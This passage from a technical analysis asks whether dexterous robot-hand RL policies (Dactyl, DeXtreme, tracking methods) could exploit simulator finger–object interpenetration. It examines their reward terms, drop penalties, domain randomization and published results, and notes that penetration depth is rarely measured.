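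The team gives the missing collisions part of the credit. The references changed at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect, but the explanation is plausible because fingers that can reach through a table can close around a marker lying on it. The policy earned reward for grasping and had no incentive to keep its fingers above the surface. This is probably the best available illustration of how training responds when fingers can pass through solid objects. But the team chose to allow this, and it involved the table, not the object in the hand, so it doesn't show that a policy would find a flaw in the contact between finger and object.

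### Two-handed grasps in two simulators

Abuelsamen's survey also cites two results on two-handed grasping. It reports a success rate of 54 per cent in Isaac Gym and about half that in MuJoCo at lower friction. The original papers show that the two results were for different grasps, although the survey treats them as the same, so the difference in success rates is not good evidence that Isaac Gym let bad grasps pass.

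*Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands* (Shao and Xiao, 2024) describes BimanGrasp, a program that searches for poses in which two Shadow Hands could hold an object. The search penalizes gaps, instability and overlap. It outputs fixed poses, so there is no trained policy that could adapt to the simulator. In *BiDexGrasp*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) later ran the program as a baseline for their own method, generating new grasps for different objects and testing them differently.

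| | Shao and Xiao | Re-run by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo |
| Objects | 900 scanned household objects | 2,000 objects from two other collections |
| Size | 20 cm | 30 to 80 cm |
| Density | 2,500 kg/m³ | 2.5 kg/m³ |
| Friction coefficient | 3 | 0.6 |
| Test | Hold for 2 seconds in each of six trials with varying gravity directions, with no more than 1.5 mm of total overlap | Resist six external disturbances |
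| Success | 54% | 27% and 30% on the two collections |
| Penetration depth | At most 1.5 mm in total for a successful grasp | 15 mm and 9 mm |

Friction alone probably doesn't account for the gap. When Shao and Xiao lowered the coefficient from 3 to 0.5 in Isaac Gym, success fell from 54 to 45 per cent, only about a third of the way to 27. Size may matter more, since their success rate also fell as objects got larger. The difference in weight should work in the opposite direction, because lighter objects were easier to hold in Isaac Gym. A solid ball 20 centimetres across weighs about 10 kilograms at 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, whereas an 80-centimetre ball weighs about 0.7 kilograms at the density in the re-run.

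Lin and colleagues also needed a squeezing motion, so they shifted each palm by a centimetre and turned the finger joints slightly. BimanGrasp's poses weren't designed for that motion. Because so much changed at once, we can't conclude from the lower score that errors in Isaac Gym's contacts inflated the higher one. Testing that would require running one saved set of grasps in both simulators with the same objects, friction, motions and success test.

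The two papers offer some evidence against the idea that overlap generally helps. Lin and colleagues compared three learned grasp generators by lifting objects from a table in MuJoCo. The generator with the deepest penetration, 33 millimetres, succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts. Another, with 22 millimetres, succeeded in 42 per cent, and their own, with 15 millimetres, succeeded in 67 per cent. If overlap usually kept objects from falling, one would expect the opposite order. The correction that pushes bodies apart may have knocked some objects loose, although nobody measured this. The generators also differ in other ways that could explain their ranking.

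Shao and Xiao also call penetration the main cause of failed grasps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they count any grasp with more than 1.5 millimetres of overlap as a failure, even if it would have held the object.

A deep overlap in a planned pose also doesn't prove that the grasp needs it. Lin and colleagues' program produced simulated grasps that averaged 15 millimetres of penetration. When they transferred grasps from this program to two other robot hands and tried them on physical objects, about 75 per cent of 260 trials succeeded. The transfer may have removed some of the penetration, but the physical hands can't have used any.

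### Overlap in recordings of human hands

Many newer policies learn by following a recorded human motion. They earn reward for keeping the hand and the object close to this reference at each moment. Overlap can also affect training through the reference itself, which may place fingers inside the object.

One example is the 3.25-millimetre overlap in GRAB, although Abuelsamen points out that the dataset doesn't specify whether this is a maximum, a mean or a median. Of five collections of two-handed motions in the survey, only OakInk-V2 publishes a figure for its own annotations, a mean overlap depth of a few millimetres. The contact labels in ARCTIC, another of the five, count a point on the hand as touching the object even when it has gone through the surface.

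Converting the motion to a robot hand can add more. This step, called retargeting, often tries to match the joint angles of the human hand. Suppose that a finger has three joints, located 95, 50 and 25 millimetres from its tip, and that each bends 3 degrees (0.052 radians) too far. For small errors, the fingertip moves by about

0.052 × (95 + 50 + 25) ≈ 9 mm

Every joint angle looks nearly right, but the fingertip is 9 millimetres off, which may be enough to put it through a thin object. A measure that only sums the joint errors can't detect this overlap, because it doesn't include the object.

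Many researchers use these recordings to train robot hands. *DexMachina* (2025), for example, takes its reference motions from ARCTIC clips. *DexDuet* (2026) compares its method with others on ARCTIC clips in the Genesis simulator and on OakInk-V2 clips in Isaac Gym.

### How a reference could teach a policy to use overlap

Dactyl's reward does not depend on how far a finger penetrates the object, but a tracking reward can directly favour penetration. Suppose the reference puts a fingertip 5 millimetres inside the object, and the reward falls with the square of the fingertip's distance from that target position. A real fingertip stops at the surface, 5 millimetres short, for a penalty of 25 units. In a simulator with soft contact, the policy can press the fingertip 2 millimetres into the object, leaving it 3 millimetres short and reducing the penalty to 9. Pressing harder therefore increases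 the reward even if the extra force does not improve the grip.

That alone wouldn't make the grip depend on overlap. But the policy would then train largely with the fingers pressed into the object, and would adapt the rest of its motion to whatever forces the simulator produces there. If those forces stabilize the object, later improvements may build on them. This argument follows from how such rewards work, but no one has tested it by training one policy on overlapping references and another on clean ones and measuring how much each relies on overlap.

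The usual success scores probably wouldn't reveal the problem. According to Abuelsamen, ManipTrans, which trains policies on OakInk-V2 recordings, counts an attempt as successful with a fingertip error of up to 6 centimetres. That is many times the overlap in the data. *DexDuet* makes the related criticism that the standard measures of whether an object follows its recorded path don't show whether the robot preserves the human's contacts, and it adds a separate contact score.

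DexTrack trains a general tracking policy in Isaac Gym, partly on demonstrations that it finds by solving easier versions of a motion first. Abuelsamen reports that the project applies its penetration-depth formula only to the reference motions, not to the motions its policy produces. DexTrack presents the policy's tolerance of "severe hand-object penetrations" in the references as a sign of robustness.

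This could be robustness, if the policy ignored the impossible reference and still moved the object correctly. But the policy might also have followed the reference and pushed the hand into the object. The success rate would be the same in both cases. Measuring penetration depth during the policy's own motion would help distinguish them, but DexTrack doesn't report it.

### Can physics repair a bad reference?

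Researchers who train on such references can reply that the simulator corrects the references. *DONIC* (2026) explains that a human motion may be physically difficult for a robot to carry out, partly because of differences in simulated contact. A tracking policy can adjust its actions as it observes the results, so it can use the reference as guidance without following it exactly.

D-Grasp provides the best support for this reply. The references that Christen and colleagues estimated from images had an average overlap of 14.9 cubic centimetres on the training set. The policy that learned from them finished with 2.7 cubic centimetres and succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the references alone. The policy's overlap figure has the limitation described above, since it comes from one moment and from meshes the simulator didn't use, but a reduction of about four-fifths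 is too large to dismiss. It shows that a policy can learn from a deeply overlapping reference without copying all of the overlap.

D-Grasp tested one simulator and one reward, so the same might not happen with others. How much physics corrects a reference pose depends on how firmly the simulator resists overlap. Soft contacts or a low cap on separation speed would let fingers stay deeper in the object. The weight of the tracking reward should also matter because it determines how much a policy gains by pressing toward an impossible pose.

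Some projects change the reference instead. According to Abuelsamen, *DexMachina* replays the converted motion with the object fixed in place, so that contact pushes the fingers out before training starts. It doesn't measure overlap afterwards. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) adjusts the reference while the policy runs. In Isaac Gym it succeeded more often than DexTrack on unseen motions and objects, and the paper attributes the difference to DexTrack treating noisy references as fixed. That suggests reference errors tend to hurt more than they help, but a higher success rate doesn't show whether the fingers stayed outside the object.

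A similar result comes from pen spinning with TopoRetarget, which limits overlap while converting human motion to a robot hand. Abuelsamen reports a success rate of 87.5 per cent on TopoRetarget's own set of pen-spinning motions, against 46.9 per cent for the best alternative. Success was higher with the cleaner references, which is the opposite of what one might expect if policies had been relying on overlap in them, although the methods differed in other ways too. TopoRetarget measures overlap only in the references, so it doesn't show how deep the fingers went once a policy was spinning the pen.

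### Nobody reports the depth while a policy is running

The same omission appears in all 113 methods that Abuelsamen surveyed in October 2026. None reports how far the hand sank into the object in the simulation its own policy ran in. D-Grasp came closest, but it measured the overlap volume afterwards, on different meshes. The survey includes 31 papers on in-hand reorientation, the task that Dactyl made standard. Neither the survey nor the papers discussed here document a reorientation policy that profited from overlap, but they also contain no measurements that would rule it out.

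The missing figure isn't especially hard to compute. NVIDIA's code for simulated assembly tasks already calculates an overlap depth for every copy of a scene, and Abuelsamen estimates that a hand project would need only a few more lines. But the standard tools don't offer it by default. Isaac Lab's contact sensor gives the force, duration and average location of a contact, but no depth. Simulators with soft contact allow objects to overlap, yet some researchers seem to regard the problem as solved. ArtiGrasp, a project on two-handed grasping, leaves out the measure on the grounds that a physics simulation "exhibits no interpenetration".

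According to Abuelsamen's notes on each paper, 85 of the 113 methods don't address penetration, 12 deal with it in some way, mostly by checking references, and the other 16 are unclear. Abuelsamen prepared the notes with help from a language model, and a detail missed in the process would look the same as one the paper never gave, so the count of 85 depends on how carefully the papers were read.

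To test the notes, Abuelsamen drew 25 of the 85 papers at random, searched their full text and any released code for measurements of overlap, and found none. Similar checks on other items, such as the number of trials, had recovered 20 to 45 per cent of the values that seemed to be missing, so the notes were more reliable on overlap than on those items.

A sample of 25 could still have missed exceptions. If eight of the 85 papers had reported a depth, the chance of missing all eight would have been about 5 per cent. Abuelsamen therefore gives eight as the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The limit doesn't cover the 16 unsettled papers, or any that the survey didn't find.

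The survey has probably missed some relevant papers, as it acknowledges. The original search missed D-Grasp, the most relevant paper, even though another paper in the collection used it as a baseline. Abuelsamen added it three weeks after the search closed. The survey also favours recent preprints in English. The error about the two-handed grasps is another reason to check the survey's individual claims against the original papers. The central finding looks sounder than any of those details, because a single paper with a measured depth would refute it and the follow-up check looked for such a paper.

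## How did OpenAI's Dactyl set its drop penalty and randomization?

Dactyl's reward puts fixed values on reaching a target and on dropping the block. At each action, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the policy

r = dₜ − dₜ₊₁, plus 5 if the block has reached its target, minus 20 if it has dropped

where d is again the angle to the target, in radians. No term depends on contact, force or overlap. The team doesn't explain why it chose −20, or how the simulator decides that the block has dropped. The test for a drop would matter if a block could hang from a finger lodged inside it, because the block might then be below the palm but still attached to the hand.

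OpenAI developed Dactyl's simulator from the hand tasks of Plappert and colleagues and added the drop penalty. Some versions of the original block task set a target orientation but no target position, so a block that fell out of the hand and landed in the right orientation would have counted as a success.

### What a drop costs

Consider one turn on its own. A 90-degree turn is 1.57 radians, so it earns up to 1.57 + 5, or about 6.6. It may earn only 6.2, because the simulator sets a new target once the block is within 0.4 radians of the old one. Let p be the chance of dropping the block, and suppose that a failed turn earns no progress. The attempt then raises the expected reward if

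6.6(1 − p) − 20p > 0, which means p < 6.6 / 26.6 ≈ 0.25

With no later targets, attempting the rotation increases the expected reward if the chance of a drop is below about one quarter. A half turn, the largest possible rotation, raises this limit only to 29 per cent, because most of the reward comes from the fixed bonus.

The fall reset adds the loss of every later target. Call the value of those targets V. If a policy could skip a risky turn and go on to the next target, attempting the turn would pay only if

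p < 6.6 / (6.6 + 20 + V)

V depends on how quickly the policy reaches targets, because Dactyl discounts reward by a factor of 0.998 at every action. If the policy reaches a target every 4 seconds, or 50 actions, and never drops the block again, each target is worth about 90 per cent as much as the one before it, and the 49 targets after the first add up to about 62. The limit on p then falls to 6.6 / 88.6, or about 7 per cent.

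Dactyl's rules don't allow skipping. A policy that waits times out after 8 seconds, which also ends the episode but without the penalty. The later targets make an attempt more attractive relative to waiting. With V at 62, trying gives a higher expected reward than waiting even at a 77 per cent chance of a drop. The lower limit is relevant when there is a safer way to make the same turn. Each extra percentage point of drop risk lowers expected reward by about 0.27 if it affects only the current turn, and by about 0.89 if 49 more targets depend on that turn.

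The drop penalty therefore matters most early in training. When a policy rarely reaches a second target, the penalty accounts for 20 of the 26.6 points lost in a drop. For a skilled policy, it accounts for 20 of 88.6, and most of the loss comes from the fall reset.

On these figures, if lodging a finger in the block cut the chance of a drop from 3 per cent to 1 per cent per turn, a skilled policy would gain about 1.8 in reward per turn, more than it earns for the turning itself. A firm, legitimate grip that reduced drops equally would earn the same. Andrychowicz and colleagues report no experiment with a different penalty, so their results don't show whether the penalty of −20 encouraged secure grips of either kind.

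### What the team randomized

At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new physical properties for the hand and the block and kept them fixed until the episode ended.

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default |
| Mass of the block and of each part of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times |
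| Actuator gain (torque per radian of error in the joint angle) | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | Normal noise with a spread of 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, along each axis | Normal noise with a spread of 0.4 m/s² |

The team also added "unmodeled effects", meaning behaviour of the real robot that MuJoCo didn't simulate. In each episode, every actuator had a 50 per cent chance of responding one action late, or about 80 milliseconds, for the whole episode. Noise changed every command by around 5 per cent of its range. The simulator also modelled backlash, the slack in the tendons that delays a joint when it reverses direction. It occasionally froze a fingertip's reported position for a second, because the real motion-capture system sometimes lost track of a marker.

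The same group of effects included random pushes on the block. For each episode the simulator drew the probability of a push at each action from between 0.1 and 10 per cent, on a logarithmic scale. A typical episode had a push about every 8 seconds. Along each axis the force had a standard deviation of 1 m/s² times the block's mass, or roughly a tenth of its weight. It faded by 1 per cent per action, so it took more than 5 seconds to halve. Such a push would test a precarious hold, but it is small compared with a squeeze of several newtons.

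Noise also affected what the policy observed. The block's reported position had an error with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres that stayed fixed for the episode, plus 1 millimetre of fresh noise at each action. For fingertip positions, the fixed error was 1 millimetre and the fresh noise 2 millimetres, with a further offset for badly placed markers. A policy with such readings would struggle to steer a fingertip to a precise depth inside the block, but it wouldn't need that precision if pressing hard were enough to sink the finger in.

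The length of the physics step also varied, from a minimum of 8 milliseconds. The random extra time averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. Plappert and colleagues had used steps of 2 milliseconds, in which a finger's remaining approach speed adds at most a quarter as much overlap. OpenAI's *Robogym* (2020), the code release that includes later versions of the Dactyl environments, describes the number of physics steps per action as a way to balance accuracy against training speed.

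Before randomizing, the team calibrated the centre of the ranges against the real hand. The team moved each finger to its limits and then back and forth, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and adjusted 264 parameters until the joint angles matched. The parameters included the actuators' gains and force limits, so calibrating them should make extreme finger forces less likely. But the fingers moved without an object, so the team couldn't learn from this procedure how a fingertip should press against a block.

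The paper's appendix on the simulator describes these settings in detail but doesn't give the solver, iteration count or contact softness, so readers can't use it to work out how far Dactyl's fingers sank into the block during training.

### How the policies did on the physical hand

To find out which randomizations mattered, the team trained five policies with different groups of them left out and ran each policy ten times on the physical hand. The score was the number of consecutive successes. A run ended at 50 successes, when the block dropped, or when the policy spent 80 seconds on one target. The last column is a rough conversion of the mean score, assuming the chance of failure is the same at every target.

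| Randomization in training | Median | Mean | Best and worst run | Chance of failing at each target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 | 50 and 1 | 5% |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 and 1 | 6% |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 7 and 1 | 22% |
| No unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 and 0 | 22% |
| None | 0 | 1.1 | 6 and 0 | 48% |

The team interleaved the runs so that wear on the robot wouldn't favour one policy. Each row covers only ten runs of one trained policy, but the drop from 13 to 2 is too large to attribute to luck in the trials. The effect of observation noise is much less certain. It looked more important when cameras replaced motion capture for locating the block, since leaving out the noise then lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

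Randomization made the policy more robust but slowed training. Without it, a policy learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated experience, which took an hour and a half of real time. With everything randomized, reaching the same performance took about 100 years of simulated experience and 50 hours of real time.

The results are consistent with the unrandomized policy having exploited contact errors, but they don't show that it did. That policy also trained without delays, backlash or noisy commands, any of which could make a turn fail. The policy trained without unmodeled effects had experienced varied friction and mass but still managed a median of only 2 turns. Because the unmodeled effects include both actuator faults and random pushes on the block, the experiment can't show which of them the policy needed.

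Even the fully randomized policy did much better in simulation than on the physical hand. Over 100 simulated trials, it reached a median of 50 targets, the maximum. Its mean of 43.4 corresponds to failing at about 0.6 per cent of targets, so the policy failed roughly eight times as often on the physical hand. An octagonal prism was harder, with medians of 30 in simulation and 5 on the hand.

On the physical hand, the policy most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist down. A false grip could be the cause, since a tilted palm carries less of the weight. But the same joint also broke most often, probably because it bore the heaviest load, so a poorly modelled wrist would explain the drops equally well.

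The team then locked the wrist and fine-tuned the policy. The median on the physical hand rose to 28.5 and the mean to 26.4, while the simulated mean barely changed, from 43.4 to 44.2. Each policy had only ten runs, done at different times, and the difference in hardware means is only slightly larger than its standard error. Still, Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that the new policy handled the block more deliberately and used recognizable grasps more often, so the simulated score may have largely missed a real improvement.

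Dactyl never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a sphere. OpenAI's team offers two possible reasons but tested neither. The team hadn't randomized any of MuJoCo's rolling parameters, so the policy may have adapted to one particular way of rolling. A sphere may also be more sensitive to small features of the hand that the simulator left out, such as screw holes. In other runs, the edge of an object sometimes caught in one of these holes.

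### What randomization can remove

Randomization is sometimes credited with preventing exploits, and for some exploits the reasoning is sound. Suppose that a trick adds a to the return in a fraction q of the sampled simulators and costs c in the others. Training favours it if

q·a > (1 − q)·c

Dactyl's friction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times the default, so a grip that holds only above 1.2 times the default would work in about 17 per cent of episodes. If the grip gains as much return when it holds as it loses when it fails, it lowers the average return, and training should discourage it.

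The method doesn't discourage an exploit if every sampled simulator shares the error behind it, because q is then 1 and the expected penalty in the inequality is zero. Widening the friction range doesn't help in that case unless the exploit depends on friction.

Several of Dactyl's randomizations change the size of a contact error but never remove it. The physics step is never shorter than 8 milliseconds, so an exploit that depends on coarse steps would work in every episode. Mass may also affect penetration depth. In the earlier example of a 5-newton squeeze on a 50-gram block, the depth would change from 2 millimetres to 4 millimetres at half the mass and 1.3 millimetres at one and a half times the mass, if MuJoCo recalculates the softness for each new mass. A policy would have to tolerate that variation, but its fingers could still penetrate every block.

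Dactyl's policy is a recurrent network, so it has a memory that carries information from one action to the next. After it had handled a block for 5 seconds, its internal state could be used to predict correctly, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy with this kind of memory could use a trick only in the simulators where it works, so the trick no longer has to work on average across all of them.

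A policy that exploits an error in only some simulators must also learn a legitimate method for the others, and it could fall back on that method with a real block. Memory seems to have helped transfer, since policy networks without it reached medians of only 3 to 3.5 consecutive successful rotations on hardware. But a policy has no reason to learn a fallback if the error is present in every training simulator, and the paper doesn't establish that any of them were free of interpenetration errors.

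Dactyl's performance on the physical hand limits how much it could have relied on overlap. Real fingers can't enter a block, and the fully randomized policy once reached 50 targets in a row with them, which a policy that depended on overlap for every turn couldn't have done. It might still have depended on overlap for a few difficult turns and dropped the block at those. That would be consistent with the gap between simulation and reality, but so would many errors unrelated to contact.

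Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't look for contact or interpenetration exploits. The main text reports no finger passing through the block, but it also gives no penetration depths or contact forces, and the team didn't rerun a trained policy with firmer contacts or a shorter time step. Later researchers have mostly made claims about the issue without testing them. According to Abuelsamen, the pen-spinning project PenSpin asserts that even extensive randomization can't bridge the "pure physics gap" by itself, but reports no experiment that isolates the gap.

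### The Rubik's Cube and automatic domain randomization

The team had to choose Dactyl's randomization ranges by hand, which took months of adjusting the simulator and testing on the robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which sets the ranges during training. They kept the 2018 reward, including +5 for reaching a target and −20 for a drop, and used it for both the block and a Rubik's Cube.

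Automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real robot, so each property's upper and lower boundaries are initially equal. It repeatedly picks one property, fixes it at one of its boundaries, draws the others from their current ranges and runs the policy. After 240 runs at the same boundary, ADR averages the number of targets the policy reached per run. If the average is at least 20, ADR moves the boundary outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, ADR moves the boundary inward by the same amount.

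The usual measure of progress is the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges:

H = (1/n) · Σ log(upperᵢ − lowerᵢ)

where n is the number of properties and the unit is nats per dimension. An increase of 0.1 means that the ranges are about 10 per cent wider on average. A negative value just means that a typical range is narrower than 1 in ADR's own units. The method remains in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) reports the same measure on the block task from *DeXtreme* (2022), a project that applied ADR to an Allegro Hand in a GPU simulator.

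Akkaya and colleagues tested several block policies on the physical hand, running each ten times. The simulated figures come from 500 trials per policy, except in the first row, which repeats the 2018 result.

| Policy | Nats per dimension | Simulated mean | Physical mean | Physical median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
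| New policy, 2018 ranges | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

Policies with wider ranges transferred better, but the ADR rows don't isolate the effect of width because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run after roughly 0.6, 4 and 14 days, and the two largest policies trained for even longer, with more computers. The fairest comparison is between the large ADR policy and the new policy with the 2018 ranges, which had the same training time and settings. On the physical robot, the large ADR policy had a median score of 11.5, compared with 1 for the policy with the 2018 ranges, although the latter scored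 slightly higher in simulation.

The second row is a reason to be cautious about hardware scores in general. The same policy that reached a median of 13 in 2018 reached only 2 a year later. Changes to the robot are the likelier cause. Among other changes, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and manually retuned the motors' torque limits. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that changes to the simulator also contributed, but a new simulator can't affect how an already trained policy performs on a physical hand. The drop was as large as the one from leaving out all physics randomization in the 2018 experiment.

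Other small differences had mattered before. OpenAI recounts that one engineer kept getting much better results than colleagues from the same policy because a faster laptop hid a timing bug. When Akkaya and colleagues improved their model of the hand's joints and tendons, the mean number of face rotations on a simplified Rubik's Cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3. They matched the model to the movement of the joints, not to the forces at the fingertips. These cases don't rule out contact errors, but they show that much of a transfer failure can have other causes.

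ADR also varied some properties much more widely than the 2018 project had. By the end of training, the block's mass ranged from 23 to 179 grams, nearly a factor of eight, compared with a factor of three in 2018. The time between actions ranged from 50 to 150 milliseconds. If each action still covered ten physics steps, the default in *Robogym*, the physics step would have ranged from 5 to 15 milliseconds. Some episodes would then have had shorter steps than any Dactyl trained on, so a grip that needed steps of 8 milliseconds or more would sometimes have failed.

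### Contact settings in the 2019 simulators

Akkaya and colleagues varied contact softness, the setting that most directly affects overlap, for the Rubik's Cube but not for the block. For the cube, ADR adjusted both of MuJoCo's softness parameters, solref and solimp. It also adjusted the sliding, spinning and rolling friction of the cube and hand, and the distances at which contacts begin to act. For the block, the randomized parameters include friction and one contact distance.

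The best block policy therefore reached a median of 42 on the physical hand without training on deliberately varied softness. This suggests that good transfer doesn't require such variation, at least for a block on an upturned palm. The team didn't measure penetration depth, so the result doesn't show that the policy ignored overlap.

Varying the softness should make it harder for a policy to rely on one depth, but the overlap still never reaches zero. It is unclear whether the extra variation helped. The Rubik's Cube policy trained with the 2018 ranges reached a median of 2 on the physical robot, and an ADR policy with the same training time reached 3. The best ADR policy reached 22, but it trained for months, and ADR varied many other properties too.

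Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that ADR can't randomize an effect that the simulator doesn't model. As a partial remedy, they added a random network adversary. At the start of each episode, the simulator creates a small neural network with random weights, which disturbs the policy's commands and pushes and twists the object. The random networks led to better transfer between simulators than adversaries trained to make the policy fail, which the team attributes to the random networks' greater variety. These disturbances could shake an object out of a weak false grip. But the contact solver that allows the false grip also calculates how the object responds, so a grip that overlap makes strong enough would still hold.

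The Rubik's Cube simulator also contains overlap that the team wanted. A real cube has some give, which lets a face turn even when the layers aren't perfectly aligned, but the simulated cube is made of 26 rigid pieces. The team tried adding springs to reproduce the give, but found that MuJoCo's soft contacts already behaved similarly because they let the pieces sink slightly into each other under load. The team also bevelled the pieces' edges by 1.4 millimetres because sharp-edged pieces jammed too easily.

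A policy trained on this cube might well do worse if the contacts between the cube's pieces were perfectly hard. That wouldn't make its behaviour a contact exploit, because the overlap between pieces represents a property of the real cube, and removing it would make the simulator less accurate. Overlap between a fingertip and the cube is harder to judge. Some of it may represent soft rubber, but the team did only a rudimentary calibration of the cube and reports no comparison with how far a real fingertip deforms.

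## How did later GPU-simulated projects set their rewards and randomization?

Dactyl's reward subtracts 20 points when the block falls. When NVIDIA rebuilt the task for Isaac Gym, it included a drop penalty in the code but set it to zero. *DeXtreme* reused the Isaac Gym reward with a few changes. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose*, the documentation for another simulator's version, calls the task a classic benchmark.

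### Isaac Gym's hand tasks

Makoviychuk and colleagues built cube-turning tasks for the Shadow Hand and the Allegro Hand. Both tasks use a physics step of 1/120 of a second, or 8.3 milliseconds. Dactyl's step was at least 8 milliseconds, so moving to GPUs didn't make the steps much coarser.

The Shadow Hand task has two variants. In the Standard variant, the policy acts 60 times a second, observes measurements that might not be available on a real hand, and trains without randomization. The OpenAI variant acts 20 times a second and follows Dactyl's observations and randomization. Training runs 16,384 copies of the scene at once, or 8,192 if the policy has memory.

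Both variants use the same reward at each action:

r = 1/(d + 0.1) − 10x − 0.0002·Σa², plus 250 if the cube has reached its target orientation

Here d is the angle to the target in radians, x is the cube's distance in metres from a fixed target position, and a stands for the policy's commands. The reward function's code, printed in the paper, adds a fall penalty once x reaches 0.24 metres. A comment in the code lists this penalty as part of the total reward, but its given value is 0.0.

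In the printed code, the 250 bonus depends only on the angle, so a cube falling out of the hand would still trigger it by passing through the target orientation.

The paper gives the angle as 2·arcsin(max(1, …)), which would be 180 degrees for every orientation. The code instead limits the quantity inside the arcsin to at most 1, so the paper's equation must be a mistake.

For the OpenAI variant, Makoviychuk and colleagues copied Dactyl's physics ranges and random pushes on the object but left out action delays and tendon slack. Those omissions could matter on hardware, because the median number of targets Dactyl reached in a row fell from 13 to 2 without the group of effects that included them. However, Makoviychuk and colleagues trained the Shadow Hand only in simulation. Their policy with memory reached 37 targets in a row after less than six hours on one GPU, compared with about 17 hours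 on OpenAI's cluster. That result measures training speed and can't show whether the policy's contacts were realistic.

### DeXtreme's reward

*DeXtreme* moved the task to a physical Allegro Hand with a fixed wrist and used three ordinary cameras to locate a 6.5-centimetre cube. Its best policy trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. The team estimates that equivalent cloud computing would cost under $1,000, compared with about $216,000 for OpenAI's 2019 block policy, which trained for two weeks.

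The paper gives a reason for each term of the reward.

| Term | Value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1/(d + 0.1) | Bring the cube close to its target |
| Position | −10 × distance from a fixed target position | Encourage the cube to stay in the hand |
| Action | −0.001 × squared action | Prevent actions that are too large |
| Change of action | −0.25 × squared change in the joint targets | Prevent rapid changes |
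| Joint speed | −0.003 × squared joint speed | Stop the fingers from moving too quickly |
| Reaching the target | +250 when d is below 0.1 | Large reward for success |

When the cube is 90 degrees from its target, d is 1.57 radians and the rotation reward is 1/1.67, or about 0.6 per action. The reward rises to 5 at the edge of the success zone, where d is 0.1. The penalty for a cube 5 centimetres from its target position is 0.5 per action, which cancels most of the rotation reward at 90 degrees.

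These amounts accumulate, although each is small compared with the bonus. The policy acts 30 times a second with a discount factor of 0.998, so a constant reward adds up to 500 times its per-action value if the episode continues indefinitely. A permanent offset of 5 centimetres therefore reduces the discounted return by 250, which equals the bonus for one target.

### What a fall costs without a drop penalty

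The table contains no drop penalty. According to Abuelsamen, *DeXtreme* ends the episode when the cube is 0.24 metres from its target position. A cube that falls freely from the target position takes about seven actions to travel that far, and the position term deducts roughly 8 points on the way. Most of the loss from a drop is the reward that the policy would have collected afterwards.

If a policy can hold the cube at the target position but can't turn it the remaining 90 degrees to its target orientation, it earns 0.6 per action, or about 300 in total. It would lose that future reward if the cube fell. A skilled policy that reaches a target every 4 seconds, turning the cube steadily through 90 degrees each time, would lose about 1,600.

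The two projects use different reward scales, so dividing these losses by the bonus makes them easier to compare. The Dactyl figures use the same pace and the earlier estimate of 62 for the later targets.

| | Dactyl | *DeXtreme* |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a target | 5 | 250 |
| Drop penalty | 20 | 0 |
| Cost of a fall if the policy can only hold the object | 20, or 4 bonuses | about 300, or 1.2 bonuses |
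| Cost of a fall if it reaches a target every 4 seconds | about 82, or 16 bonuses | about 1,600, or 6.5 bonuses |

Relative to the reward for a success, a fall loses the policy less reward in *DeXtreme* than in the earlier project, at both stages. Part of the difference comes from the discount. Both projects multiply future reward by 0.998 at each action, but *DeXtreme*'s policy acts more often, so the value of a future reward fades over about 17 seconds instead of 40. By this measure, *DeXtreme*'s policy has less incentive to find an extremely secure grip, whether the grip is physically real or an artifact of the simulation.

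Even without the drop penalty, there is still an incentive to hold on. Dactyl rewards progress, so a policy gets no reward while the block stays still, whereas *DeXtreme* gives the rotation reward at every action while the cube is in the hand. A policy would receive that reward as reliably with a finger lodged in the cube as with a sound grip.

The formula also contains a loophole unrelated to contact. Holding the cube just outside the success zone would earn almost 5 per action, or nearly 2,500 in all, while finishing the target and continuing at the pace assumed above would earn about 1,850. By this formula, a policy would do better to stop between 0.1 and roughly 0.17 radians from the target and stay there. That band is about 4 degrees wide, too narrow to hold easily when the observations are noisy, and a time limit would also reduce the gain. The trained policies still reached targets,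 but the calculation shows how much this reward favours a steady hold.

### Would slower fingers sink less?

Penalizing movement can reduce overlap, although the team doesn't give this as a reason for the penalties. *DeXtreme*'s simulator uses time steps of 1/60 of a second, each divided into two substeps, with eight position iterations and no velocity iterations. A fingertip 5 centimetres from a joint that turns at 3 radians per second moves at 0.15 metres per second. If the contact solver misses a contact for one substep, the fingertip sinks 1.25 millimetres, or half that at half the speed.

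But the joint-speed penalty for such a movement is only 0.027 per action, while the reward for a cube near its target is 5. The team also smooths the commands with a filter, which probably limits finger speed more than the penalty does. They adjusted the filter on the physical hand to balance agility against the risk of breaking the hardware or burning the motor cables, which had happened.

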